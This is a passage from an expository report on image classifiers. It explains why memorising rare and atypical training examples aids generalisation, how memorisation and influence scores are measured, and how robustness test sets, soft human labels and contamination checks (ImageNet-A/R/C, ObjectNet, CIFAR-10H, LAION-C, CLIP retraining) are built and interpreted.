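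They also compared it with DINOv2, a strong pretrained network of the standard kind, using models of similar size trained on the same images. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, the generative classifier scored 53.0% and DINOv2 48.6%. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because an earlier classifier got them wrong, the generative classifier scored 23.3% and DINOv2 34.5%.

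## Training on rare and atypical examples

Many unusual cases belong to subtypes that appear only once or twice in a classifier's training data, or not at all. To classify a rare subtype correctly, a learner may have to fit a single example that the rest of the data contradicts. For rare subtypes, this kind of memorisation can be the only way to generalise (to do well on new inputs), although machine learning courses often present the two as opposites. However, a learner that fits every odd example also fits the mislabelled ones.

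### Storing one bat

With equal weights and the other seven animals stored, the exemplar model gave a bat a 0.40 probability of being a mammal. Suppose the designer now stores one bat with the label "mammal". The next bat has the same description, so its similarity to the stored one is 1:

before: P(mammal) = 0.553 / (0.553 + 0.835) = 0.40

after: P(mammal) = 1.553 / (1.553 + 0.835) = 0.65

One example corrects the answer for every later bat without changing the feature weights. It also lowers P(bird) for a robin from 0.88 to 0.77, because the bat and the robin differ in only one feature, but the robin is still classified as a bird.

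If someone had mislabelled the bat as a bird, P(mammal) for later bats would have fallen to 0.23. Mislabelling one robin as a mammal lowers P(bird) for robins only from 0.88 to 0.63, because the correctly labelled robin and sparrow outweigh it. A wrong label therefore does the most damage when the animal has no close neighbours in the data.

### Subtypes seen only once

Suppose a subtype makes up 1/n of all photographs and the training set contains n photographs. The chance that the subtype appears exactly once is

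n · (1/n) · (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹ ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

If a subtype makes up one in 1,000 photographs, a training set of 1,000 photographs has about a 37% chance of including it exactly once, a 37% chance of missing it, and a 26% chance of including it two or more times. With 500 such subtypes, about 184 appear once and another 184 are missing.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, uses this fact to explain why the most accurate networks fit nearly all their training examples, including atypical ones. He treats each category as a mixture of subtypes. For birds, these might be different species photographed close up or against the sky. He assumes that a learner often cannot label a subtype correctly before seeing a member of it. Fitting the only example of a subtype with frequency 1/n then improves accuracy on about 1/n of future inputs. The gain is almost zero if the subtype is far rarer,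 but a learner cannot tell from a single example how common its subtype is.

Suppose that, besides the 500 subtypes, there are another 500,000 that each make up one in a million photographs. These very rare subtypes contribute about 500 of the 1,000 training photographs, nearly all of them the only one of their subtype. The learner therefore sees about 684 subtypes only once. The 184 more common ones account for 18.4% of future photographs, while the 500 very rare ones account for only 0.05%. Since the learner cannot tell the two groups apart, it has to fit all 684 examples to get the benefit of the 184. If it instead guessed between two equally likely labels for these subtypes, its error would rise by about 9 percentage points.

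Feldman proves a general version of this result:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of single examples the classifier gets wrong

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of subtypes that appear exactly once in the training data. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subtype,

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

He calculates the increase in error for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subtype has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are each the only one of their subtype, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. If there are ten equally common categories, a learner that guesses on these examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of roughly 15%.

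The result depends on the distribution having a long tail, meaning many subtypes with frequencies near 1/n. If every subtype were either common or extremely rare, ignoring single examples would barely reduce accuracy. Feldman points to photograph collections in which human annotations show a long tail, but designers rarely know the subtype frequencies in their own data.

Even a doubtful label can be worth fitting. If there are two categories and the label of the only example of its kind has a 90% chance of being right, fitting it still brings 0.9 − 0.1 = 80% of the benefit of fitting a label known to be correct. This does not apply to a mislabelled robin among hundreds of correctly labelled ones, because the correct label can be inferred from the others.

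### Memorisation and influence scores

The memorisation score of training example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, is

mem(i) = P(model predicts yᵢ for xᵢ, trained with i) − P(model predicts yᵢ for xᵢ, trained without i)

The probabilities are taken over the random elements of training, such as a network's starting weights. If networks trained with a certain photograph label it correctly 95% of the time and networks trained without it do so 15% of the time, the photograph's score is the difference, 0.80. If we treat the exemplar model's probabilities as the chances of each answer, the bat scores 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25. The robin scores only 0.12 because the sparrow has the same description, so the model can still use the sparrow to classify the robin when the robin is left out.

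Feldman shows that the average memorisation score over a training set is almost equal to the gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data. A network with 99% accuracy on its training data and 75% on new data therefore has an average score of about 0.24.

The influence score applies the same subtraction to a different item, test item j, to measure how much training on example i changes the chance that the model classifies j correctly. The stored bat has an influence of 0.25 on a new bat and −0.11 on a robin.

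Other researchers use the word "memorisation" differently. In their survey *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that no definition is widely adopted and that many papers use the word simply to mean learning or fitting. Counterfactual memorisation, a variant of Feldman's score for language models, replaces prediction of the correct label with another measure of success, such as the share of next words the model predicts correctly.

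### Removing memorised photographs

Measuring the scores directly would mean retraining a network many times without each example, which for 50,000 examples adds up to millions of runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a cheaper method:

1. Draw a random 70% of the training data and train a network on it.
2. Repeat this thousands of times with new random draws.
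3. For each example, compare the networks whose training data included it with those whose training data did not.

Each network provides evidence about every example. The study used 2,000 networks trained on ImageNet and 4,000 trained on each of two smaller collections, CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) and MNIST (handwritten digits). The scores come from networks trained on 70% of the data, so they may be somewhat higher than scores from networks trained on all of it.

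About 32% of the ImageNet examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The memorised examples were therefore more useful than average, even though they included mislabelled photographs.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for the test items that depended on these examples. They paired training and test photographs of the same category if the training photograph had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test photograph. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test photographs, of which 774 depended on only one training photograph. When the researchers removed the training photographs in these pairs and retrained the network, accuracy changed as follows:

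| CIFAR-100 test photographs | All training data | Without the paired photographs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.14% | 45.38% |

The 888 photographs make up 8.88% of the test set but account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. The long-tail theory predicts this, since each memorised example should improve accuracy on its own subtype and have little effect on anything else. MNIST had only 35 pairs, which also fits the theory, because handwritten digits vary less and each category has many more examples.

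Some of the benefit comes from flaws in the data sets. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates. A classifier in use would not usually receive a near-copy of a training photograph. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were photographs of similar objects from different series.

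Jamroż and Kurdziel (2022), in *Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks*, studied how networks arrange such categories internally. The embeddings of some categories appeared to form several compact, separate clusters, much like Feldman's subtypes, and this clustering correlated with memorisation. It did not appear in a plain convolutional network, so it depends on the network's design as well as on the data.

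Memorisation happens mostly in the learned features. Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its features fixed and fitted only new last layers to random subsets. This left 38 examples with memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The fixed features had already adapted to every example, so leaving one out when fitting the last layer made little difference. For the same reason, if a training photograph turns out to be mislabelled, refitting the last layer without it may not undo its effect.

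### Memorised sentences

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, tested the theory on three language tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive or negative, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions and answers by topic. They measured memorisation by estimating how a model's confidence in an example's label would change if that example counted slightly less in training, which avoided retraining thousands of models. On all three tasks, removing the most memorised examples lowered test accuracy more than removing random ones. For the film reviews, removing the most memorised 30% lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%.

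The film reviews also had labels for individual phrases, which let the researchers measure how typical each sentence was. Positive phrases made up 23% of the phrases in the average negative sentence, but 36% in the most memorised tenth and 15% in the least memorised tenth. A representative sentence from among the most memorised praises a film's premise before complaining about its clichés. The words the model had to memorise, such as "tremendous promise" in a negative review, tended to point to the wrong label.

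### New combinations of rare features

A memorised example can also help with items outside its own subtype. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, studied items that combine several features, each of which adds a fixed amount to the correct output. If a training item's common features are known to add up to 3 and its correct output is 5, its one rare feature must contribute 2. A model that has learned two rare features this way can predict the output for an item that has both, even if no training item had both. If the training outputs contain random errors with variance σ², the expected squared error on an item with t such features is at most about σ²t.

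In the neural network experiments, each input was a set of three images, and the task was to add up the numbers they stood for. Most images were handwritten digits, but ten were characters from other alphabets, each assigned a value and shown only once in training. Each test input contained two of these characters. The researchers trained each network with and without strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages memorisation.

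| How the network combines the images | Test loss without weight decay | Test loss with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the three separate outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Linear layer on separate features | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Two-layer network on separate features | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes the images from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

The training loss stayed below 0.06 in every case, so the differences were hard to predict from it. Memorisation helped only the networks that processed each image separately. The test used the same character images as the training data, so it shows that networks can recombine memorised items but does not show whether they would recognise a new drawing of a character they had seen once.

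Memorisation can also do harm when the main rule is wrong. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues argue that a network may first learn a shortcut, such as using the background to tell birds from mammals, and then memorise the few photographs that contradict it. The training loss falls to zero, which removes any pressure to learn shape. The memorised photographs show ordinary birds and mammals on unusual backgrounds, so learning to classify by shape would have been better than memorising them.

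### Telling atypical examples from mislabelled ones

A correctly labelled bat and a robin mislabelled as a mammal both have labels that differ from those of similar examples. Networks trained without them therefore tend to classify both as birds, and both get high memorisation scores. When Feldman and Zhang inspected photographs with scores near 1, they found a mix of atypical, highly ambiguous and mislabelled examples.

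Several other scores have the same limitation, because they measure how hard an example is but not why. The consistency score measures how often networks trained without an example classify it correctly, and it is usually close to one minus the memorisation score. Another method counts "forgetting", which is when a network classifies an example correctly and then, later in training, gets it wrong.

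They are still useful for choosing which examples a person should check. A designer can split the data into ten parts, train on nine, predict the labels of the tenth, and repeat for each part, so that every example has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. People then check the examples where the prediction and the label disagree most, ideally without seeing the label, as in the test described at the start of the report. Zheng and Jiang's method of finding the memorised words can speed this up, since a reader who sees that praise in a negative review confused the model can quickly confirm that the label is right.

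Influence scores offer another way to check a label. Training on a correctly labelled bat should improve accuracy on other bats, while training on a bat labelled "bird" should reduce it. This test needs other bats with reliable labels, so if the bat is the only one in the collection, its influence is close to zero on everything except itself, and the designer has to ask an expert or collect more bats. A few new bats with independent labels would show whether the original label is correct and give the classifier more examples of the subtype.

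### Cleaning, compression and privacy

Deleting all the examples with high scores can remove more good data than bad. Suppose 10,000 photographs include 100 with wrong labels and 200 correctly labelled members of rare subtypes, and these 300 have the highest scores. Deleting them removes every error but also every example of the rare subtypes. If someone checked the 300 photographs instead, they would correct the errors and keep the rest.

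Keeping a few wrong labels may do little harm. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, a blog post, describes "benign overfitting", in which memorised oddities distort a model's predictions only for similar inputs, and the model follows the general pattern elsewhere. A wrong label on the only bat in the training set is more serious, because the inputs most similar to it are other bats.

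Shrinking a network by compression or adding a penalty such as weight decay can limit memorisation without deleting data. These methods work somewhat like the penalty for each extra rule in a rule list, which outweighed the benefit of a rule for 40 platypuses. Feldman calculates how much such a limit increases error. If there are ten equally likely labels and no example can have a memorisation score above 0.5, the learner gets each single example wrong at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 40% of the time. In the Zipf example above, this adds about 3 percentage points to the error.

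Privacy protection limits memorisation by design, because memorised examples can allow an attacker to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A training method is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one example multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε. If a network has a 10% chance of labelling a bat correctly without a particular bat example in its training data, adding that example can raise the chance to at most 11% with ε = 0.1, or 27% with ε = 1.

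Feldman cites one set of experiments in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a collection of house numbers. In other experiments he cites, private models mostly got outliers or atypical examples wrong, and they lost more accuracy on groups with less data. A designer who must protect privacy can reduce this loss by collecting more examples of rare subtypes, so that no single one has to be memorised. Collecting more examples may not always be enough, since *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* describes prediction problems in which any sufficiently accurate method has to encode nearly all the information in many of its training examples.

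### Exceptions in a fixed feature set

A classifier with a fixed feature set can memorise an exception without misclassifying other items only if no other item has the same feature values. The bat's values are unique, so storing a single example corrected it, but the platypus has the same values as the penguin and the ostrich. In the exemplar model with the other seven animals stored, P(mammal) for the platypus is 0.20. Storing one platypus raises this to 0.41, which is still too low to classify it as a mammal. Storing a second raises it to 0.53 and corrects the platypus, but the model then classifies the penguin and the ostrich as mammals too.

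Two photographs almost never have exactly the same pixels, so a large network can memorise nearly any exception or labelling error. Feldman notes that standard networks reach over 90% accuracy on ImageNet training data even when all the labels are random. Fixed features prevent some memorisation of errors, because when a mislabelled robin has the same description as several correctly labelled ones, the classifier uses the majority label.

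A network may memorise details that don't help it classify other members of the subtype. If it recognises its one platypus photograph by a scratch in the corner, that won't help it recognise the next platypus. A fixed description omits such details unless the designer included them, so a classifier that uses one applies the stored bat's label, right or wrong, to every later bat.

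## Building a test set of atypical and intermediate cases

An ordinary test set has too few unusual items to measure how a classifier handles them. If penguins make up 1% of the photographs a classifier receives, a random test set of 200 contains about two, and accuracy on two penguins can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. With 100 penguins and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy will usually be within 8 percentage points of the true one. A designer therefore has to gather unusual cases deliberately, by naming the kinds of input to expect, collecting examples, labelling them and checking that they are new to the model.

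### Naming the kinds of input

For a classifier of birds and mammals, the list might include:

- atypical members, such as penguins and bats
- ordinary members in unusual conditions, such as a robin seen from below or in fog
- pictures in other styles, such as drawings and carvings
- intermediate cases, such as a distant animal that some zoologists take for a bird and others for a bat
- items from outside both categories, such as crabs

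Each kind of case needs its own score, because good results on a large group can hide poor results on a small one. A model that correctly classifies 90% of 900 drawings but only 30% of 100 penguins scores 84% overall.

The list should also include rules for doubtful pictures, such as a photograph of an arm with a bird tattooed on it. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) separated photographs from "renditions" such as sketches and paintings. Its guidelines counted pictures that kept fine texture as photographs and pictures with flat or simplified textures as renditions. A third label, "ambiguous", covered collages and pictures that mainly showed text.

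### Items that a model gets wrong

A quick way to find hard cases is to run a model on many photographs and keep the ones it misclassifies. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of natural photographs selected because they were difficult for ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet. The test measures whether another model shares the weaknesses of the model used to select the photographs.

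Choosing test cases by one model's errors makes scores hard to compare. Suppose two models each classify 800 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and their errors are independent. A designer keeps the 200 photographs that model A gets wrong. On this test, A scores 0% and B about 80%, although they are equally accurate. If B made the same errors as A, it would score 0% too. A low score can therefore mean either that a model is poor or that it is similar to the model used to select the photographs.

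Selecting failures also concentrates labelling errors. If 20 of the 1,000 photographs have wrong labels, and the model's answers never match the wrong labels, it appears to fail on all 20. It also fails on about 196 of the other 980. The share of wrong labels rises from 2% in the original collection to 9% in the test set, so people need to recheck the labels after selection.

### Controlled viewpoints and backgrounds

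ObjectNet shows objects from unusual camera angles and in unusual positions. It controls the viewpoint and background of its photographs instead of selecting images that models misclassify, so the selection does not depend on any model.

A designer could do the same on a small scale by photographing 20 kettles and 20 toasters, each from three angles in four rooms. The room then does not predict the label, so a classifier gains no advantage by relying on kitchens to recognise kettles. Because every object appears in every condition, the designer can also tell whether errors come from the angle, the room or a particular combination of the two.

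The score depends on how often each condition appears in the test. If a model is right about 90% of objects in normal positions and 50% of objects in unusual ones, a test with equal numbers of both gives 70%. If only 5% of the objects in use are in unusual positions, the model's accuracy in use will be 88%. Reporting accuracy separately for each condition lets readers apply their own proportions. The method also works best for things that people can move around.

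### Artificial corruptions

ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, each at five intensities, to photographs from ImageNet's validation set. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. The altered photographs keep their original labels, so nobody has to label them again. Each can also be compared directly with its clean original, since the two differ only in the corruption.

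But a robin in artificial fog is still a typical robin, so the score is weak evidence about atypical members. At high intensities, the corruption may hide the object completely, and the original label is then no longer a fair answer. The result also depends on which corruptions the designer chose. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that training methods meant to make networks more robust in general worked well only because they altered the training images in ways that resembled the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

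Designers can find out which corruptions affect a model without labels. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) alter a photograph in several ways, compute an embedding of each version and measure the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings. The radius is 0 if the alterations don't change the embedding, and it cannot exceed 1 because all the embeddings have length 1. Across six models from the CLIP and DINOv2 families, average accuracy on altered photographs was roughly a linear function of this radius. A designer could therefore measure the radius for many corruptions and build labelled tests only for those with the largest radii.

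### Drawings and other styles

ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from ImageNet's categories. It tests whether a model can recognise an object without the texture a photograph would show. A network that recognises elephants mainly by their skin will do badly on line drawings of elephants.

The people who made the pictures influence the score. Someone who draws a bird usually includes the beak and wings, while in a photograph a branch may hide both. Some drawings may therefore be easier to classify than an awkward photograph in every respect except style. Collections of renditions also contain mistakes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked such test sets in 2024 and found that at least 5% of the pictures in ImageNet-R were photographs rather than renditions.

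### Rare subgroups

Another method is to divide ordinary data into groups and report the accuracy on each. One example is the worst-group accuracies given earlier for CelebA, where blond men are a rare group.

This method measures accuracy on real inputs, but only for groups that someone thought to name. The worst-group score is also biased downwards when groups are small. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% on each of ten groups, and the test has 50 photographs of each. The lowest of the ten measured accuracies will average about 71% by chance alone. A designer can avoid this bias by finding the worst group with one set of photographs, then measuring its accuracy on new photographs of that group.

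### Older and recent scores

CLIP, the network pretrained on captioned images, makes it possible to compare several of these tests. It can classify a photograph without further training by embedding the photograph and a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a robin", and choosing the category whose caption is closest to the photograph.

The first column of results below is for a version of CLIP that OpenAI released in 2021, which divides images into 32-pixel squares. The scores are from *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023). The other two columns are from *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), who used a version with 16-pixel squares. They also tested more than 20 methods that adjust the model or its answers using the unlabelled photographs it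 receives. The last column gives the best result on each test, which is not always from the same method.

| Test | CLIP, 32-pixel squares | CLIP, 16-pixel squares | Best adjusted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.4% | 66.7% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 31.4% | 47.9% | 58.4% |
| ObjectNet | 44.1% | – | – |
| ImageNet-R | 69.2% | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet-C | – | 25.5% | 30.9% |

The two versions of CLIP differ by 3 percentage points on ImageNet but by more than 16 on ImageNet-A. A test made of one model's failures can therefore greatly enlarge the difference between two other models. ResNet-50 would score close to zero on ImageNet-A because the photographs were chosen from its failures, so that score would not indicate its accuracy elsewhere.

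The scores in the table are recent measurements of an old and fairly small model, so they do not show the limit of current technology. All four special test sets are still in use. For example, Shin and Kim (2026) used them in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* to study how well a classifier's confidence predicts its errors.

Results for corruptions vary particularly widely. CLIP lost 41 percentage points on ImageNet-C in tests by Huang and colleagues. The models that Li, Klein and colleagues tested averaged close to or above 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C. Liu and colleagues chose intensities that reflect realistic image editing and found that glass blur reduced a CLIP classifier's accuracy on ImageNet by 9.4%. These studies used different models, corruptions and intensities, so a score for "corrupted images" means little without those details.

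### Labels that record disagreement

For most atypical cases, a hard label, which names a single category, is enough because informed people agree on the category. They agree, for example, that a penguin is a bird. An intermediate case should have a soft label, which records how people's answers are divided. If 60 of 100 people call a vessel a cup and 40 call it a bowl, the label is 0.6 for "cup" and 0.4 for "bowl".

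Cross-entropy measures how well a model's probabilities p match a label q:

H(q, p) = −Σ_c q_c log p_c

Here c runs over the categories, and lower values are better. With a hard label, the loss is −log P(correct label). With a soft label, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares of human answers.

The table compares three models on the vessel. The hard label is "cup", the majority's answer.

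| Model's probability of "cup" | Correct by the hard label? | Cross-entropy, hard label | Cross-entropy, soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Yes | 0.01 | 1.85 |
| 60% | Yes | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 45% | No | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Scoring against the hard label ranks the model that gives "cup" 99% first, although 40% of people disagree with its answer. The 60% model matches the human answers exactly but scores far worse. The 45% model counts as wrong, even though it correctly treats the vessel as a close case. Scoring against the soft label ranks the 60% model first, the 45% model just behind it and the 99% model last.

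The hard label may also be due to chance. If 60% of all people would say "cup" and the rest "bowl", most of a random group of five will say "bowl" about 32% of the time. With 51 people, this still happens about 7% of the time. A test with one label per item then rewards models for matching the people who happened to be asked.

The quality of soft labels depends on who provides them. If 30% of a group of volunteers believe that a platypus is a bird, a soft label makes their mistake look like real ambiguity. For such an item, a designer should ask zoologists if the goal is the zoological answer, but keep the volunteers' answers if the goal is to predict what the public will say.

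### CIFAR-10H

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected soft labels for all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The images are 32 × 32 pixel colour pictures of airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The researchers chose this set partly because it contains many images near category boundaries. People also make so few errors on sharp photographs of clearly different objects that 50 answers per picture would reveal little.

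They recruited 2,571 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. After some practice, each person classified 200 images, 20 from each category, by clicking one of ten labels arranged around the image. The researchers asked for quick and accurate answers but set no time limit. The order of the labels varied between people, so that a preference for one position would not favour any category. To check attention, the researchers showed an obvious image every 20 trials and excluded the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right. This left 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per image.

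With 51 judgements, a measured split of 60 to 40 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The collection therefore reliably distinguishes clear images from disputed ones, but gives only a rough estimate of the split for a single image. People also disagree about these images for a different reason than they disagree about olives. Someone who cannot tell whether a blurred shape is a cat or a dog still believes that it is one or the other. A sharper photograph would settle that question, but not whether an olive is a fruit.

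To find out whether soft labels improve training, the researchers trained eight kinds of network on these images, once with soft labels and once with the usual hard ones. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which were new to these networks, and on several other collections. The collection least similar to CIFAR-10 was ImageNet-Far, in which the "deer" include ibexes and gazelles and the "horses" include zebras.

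| Test and measure | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| ImageNet-Far, accuracy | 49.4% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far, cross-entropy | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Training with soft labels improved accuracy slightly for every network on every test. It had a much larger effect on confidence. The networks trained this way were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. Their second choice also matched people's second choice about 5% more often.

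Discouraging extreme confidence in general could have produced the improvement, even without human answers. Peterson and colleagues therefore compared several ways to further train networks that had already learned CIFAR-10. One, mixup, blends pairs of images and their labels. Another gave every image in a category the same average spread of answers. The results for VGG, one of the networks, show the cross-entropy against both kinds of label.

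| Further training | Against human answers | Against hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Hard labels | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Mixup | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Average answers for the category | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Answers for each image | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| One randomly drawn human answer at a time | 0.35 | 0.21 |

All the methods of further training look about equally good when tested against hard labels. Only the test against human answers shows that training on the answers for each image helped VGG most. The gain therefore depends on information about which images people find difficult, as well as on making the network less confident.

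Drawing one person's answer at a time works almost as well as using the full soft label because the average loss over many draws is the same. A designer can therefore store each person's answer as a separate label. This keeps more information than a majority vote, which discards the minority's answers.

### Checking whether the cases are new

A test set is contaminated if a model's training data contain its items or others very like them. In sample contamination, the training data include copies or near-copies of the test pictures, which can raise the model's score by letting it answer from memory. In domain contamination, the training data include different pictures of the same kind, such as other people's sketches of dogs. Training on these teaches the model something useful and can also raise its score, but the score then no longer shows how the model would handle a style it has never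 seen.

Researchers built ImageNet-R and similar tests to contain pictures unlike those in ImageNet, but these pictures may still resemble ones in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues searched LAION-400M for near-copies of test pictures, meaning pictures that differ only by a small shift or crop. They found near-copies of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches, while ImageNet's training data had near-copies of only 0.04%. By contrast, ImageNet's training data had near-copies of 2.67% of ImageNet's validation photographs, and LAION-400M had near-copies of only 0.14%.

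They also measured how closely each sketch resembled its nearest neighbour in the training data, using the angle between CLIP embeddings. CLIP correctly classified about 35% of the sketches with no similar neighbour and up to 69% of those with a near-copy. The near-copies may not have caused the higher accuracy, because a sketch of a common object in a common pose may be easy for a model and also have many similar pictures on the web.

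### Retraining CLIP without near-copies

To test for a causal effect, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed images similar to the test pictures from the training data and retrained CLIP from scratch. They started with about 200 million images from LAION-400M, after removing duplicates, and added ImageNet's training photographs. To make the remaining data no more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet was, they found the ImageNet photograph most similar to each test picture and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test picture than that photograph was. For example, if the closest ImageNet photograph to a sketch of a dog had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every LAION image whose similarity to the sketch was above 0.6.

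| Test | Images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.1 million | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 44.0% | 43.7% |

Similar pictures in the training data had helped CLIP with sketches and renditions, but it kept most of its accuracy when retrained without them. A network trained only on ImageNet that matched the retrained CLIP on ordinary photographs would be expected to reach about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, about 30 percentage points below the retrained CLIP. The researchers concluded that near-copies could not explain most of CLIP's success and that some other property of its training data must be responsible.

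### Retraining CLIP without drawings

The 2024 follow-up looked for that property. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 random LAION images as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that could sort the rest. They set the threshold so that 98% of the pictures classified as photographs in a validation set really were photographs. This filter produced LAION-Natural, a collection of 57 million images, almost all of them photographs. A similar filter produced a collection of 16 million renditions. The researchers also removed misplaced pictures from the tests.

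The table shows the average accuracy of CLIP models trained on LAION-Natural or on other collections of the same size. The models were tested on five cleaned test sets of photographs, including ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and seven of renditions, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

| 57 million training images | Tests with photographs | Tests with renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only (LAION-Natural) | 39.7% | 17.8% |
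| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random images from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs rose slightly. The random images also included many ambiguous pictures, but their absence from LAION-Natural probably does not explain the drop. The mixed collection differs from LAION-Natural only in having renditions in place of 13 million photographs, and training on it restored the lost accuracy. Before the researchers cleaned the tests, misplaced photographs had raised the photograph-trained model's score on renditions to 22.0%.

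The two studies removed different images, so their results do not necessarily conflict, although the later study says that it directly challenges the earlier one. Removing the images closest to a test sketch of a dog deletes its near-copies and perhaps other sketches of dogs in the same pose, but it leaves thousands of sketches of cats, cars and chairs. The later study applied its new classifiers to the data left by the earlier one and found that at least 6.4% of the images, more than 10 million, were still renditions. The earlier paper had noted that sketches of other objects remained and asked whether CLIP might combine them with photographs of dogs to recognise a sketched dog.

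Both results can therefore be correct. Near-copies account for a small part of CLIP's accuracy on renditions, and having seen many renditions accounts for much more. Some ability carries over from photographs alone, since 17.8% is far above chance for tests with hundreds of categories. A model trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. The researchers used a small version of CLIP and at most 57 million images in these comparisons. The relative loss was stable from 4 million to 57 million images, so it plausibly also applies to larger collections, but they did not test this.

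The choice of test items depends on the purpose of the test. If users will send sketches and the model has trained on many other sketches, a test with new sketches gives a fair estimate of its accuracy in use. A test of how well the model handles something unforeseen needs a kind of picture that was absent from training. When the training data are available, the designer can search them for the nearest neighbours of each test item and report accuracy separately for items with and without close matches. When the training data are secret, the safest choice is to take new photographs and keep them off the web.

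### LAION-C

Web collections now contain so many blurred, noisy and compressed pictures that the distortions in ImageNet-C are no longer new to most large models. Li, Klein and colleagues therefore invented six distortions that almost never occur on the web. They applied each one at five intensities to 273 ImageNet photographs in each of 16 broad categories, such as "bird", "chair" and "fruit", which gives about 131,000 images. They removed photographs with objects from two categories, so each original has a clear correct answer. They set the highest intensity so that either people or a standard network could only guess.

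Showing that the distortions are new is harder than inventing them. The researchers easily found LAION images that resembled those in ImageNet-C. They also compared the statistics of CLIP embeddings for whole datasets and obtained a distance from LAION of about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. Models also do worse on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence because a familiar distortion can still be difficult.

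A distortion could also destroy the object and make the task impossible. To check this, the researchers took a large network pretrained on LAION and trained it further on other photographs with the same distortions. The middle columns of the table show its accuracy before and after this training. The last column compares the best of 19 people with the best model.

| Distortion | Effect on the picture | Before | After | Best person and best model |
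|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% | Similar |
| Glitched | Shifts horizontal strips and colours | 69.8% | 96.8% | Similar |
| Vertical Lines | Rebuilds the picture from bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | Similar, but people lead at the highest intensity |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers it with overlapping shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | Model well ahead |
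| Stickers | Covers it with pieces of other pictures | 24.6% | 67.4% | Model well ahead |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Makes alternate squares lighter and darker | 88.2% | 97.8% | Model well ahead |

The large gains show that the distorted pictures still contain enough information to identify most objects. Because the network was trained on exactly these distortions, the gains are not evidence that it became more robust in general.

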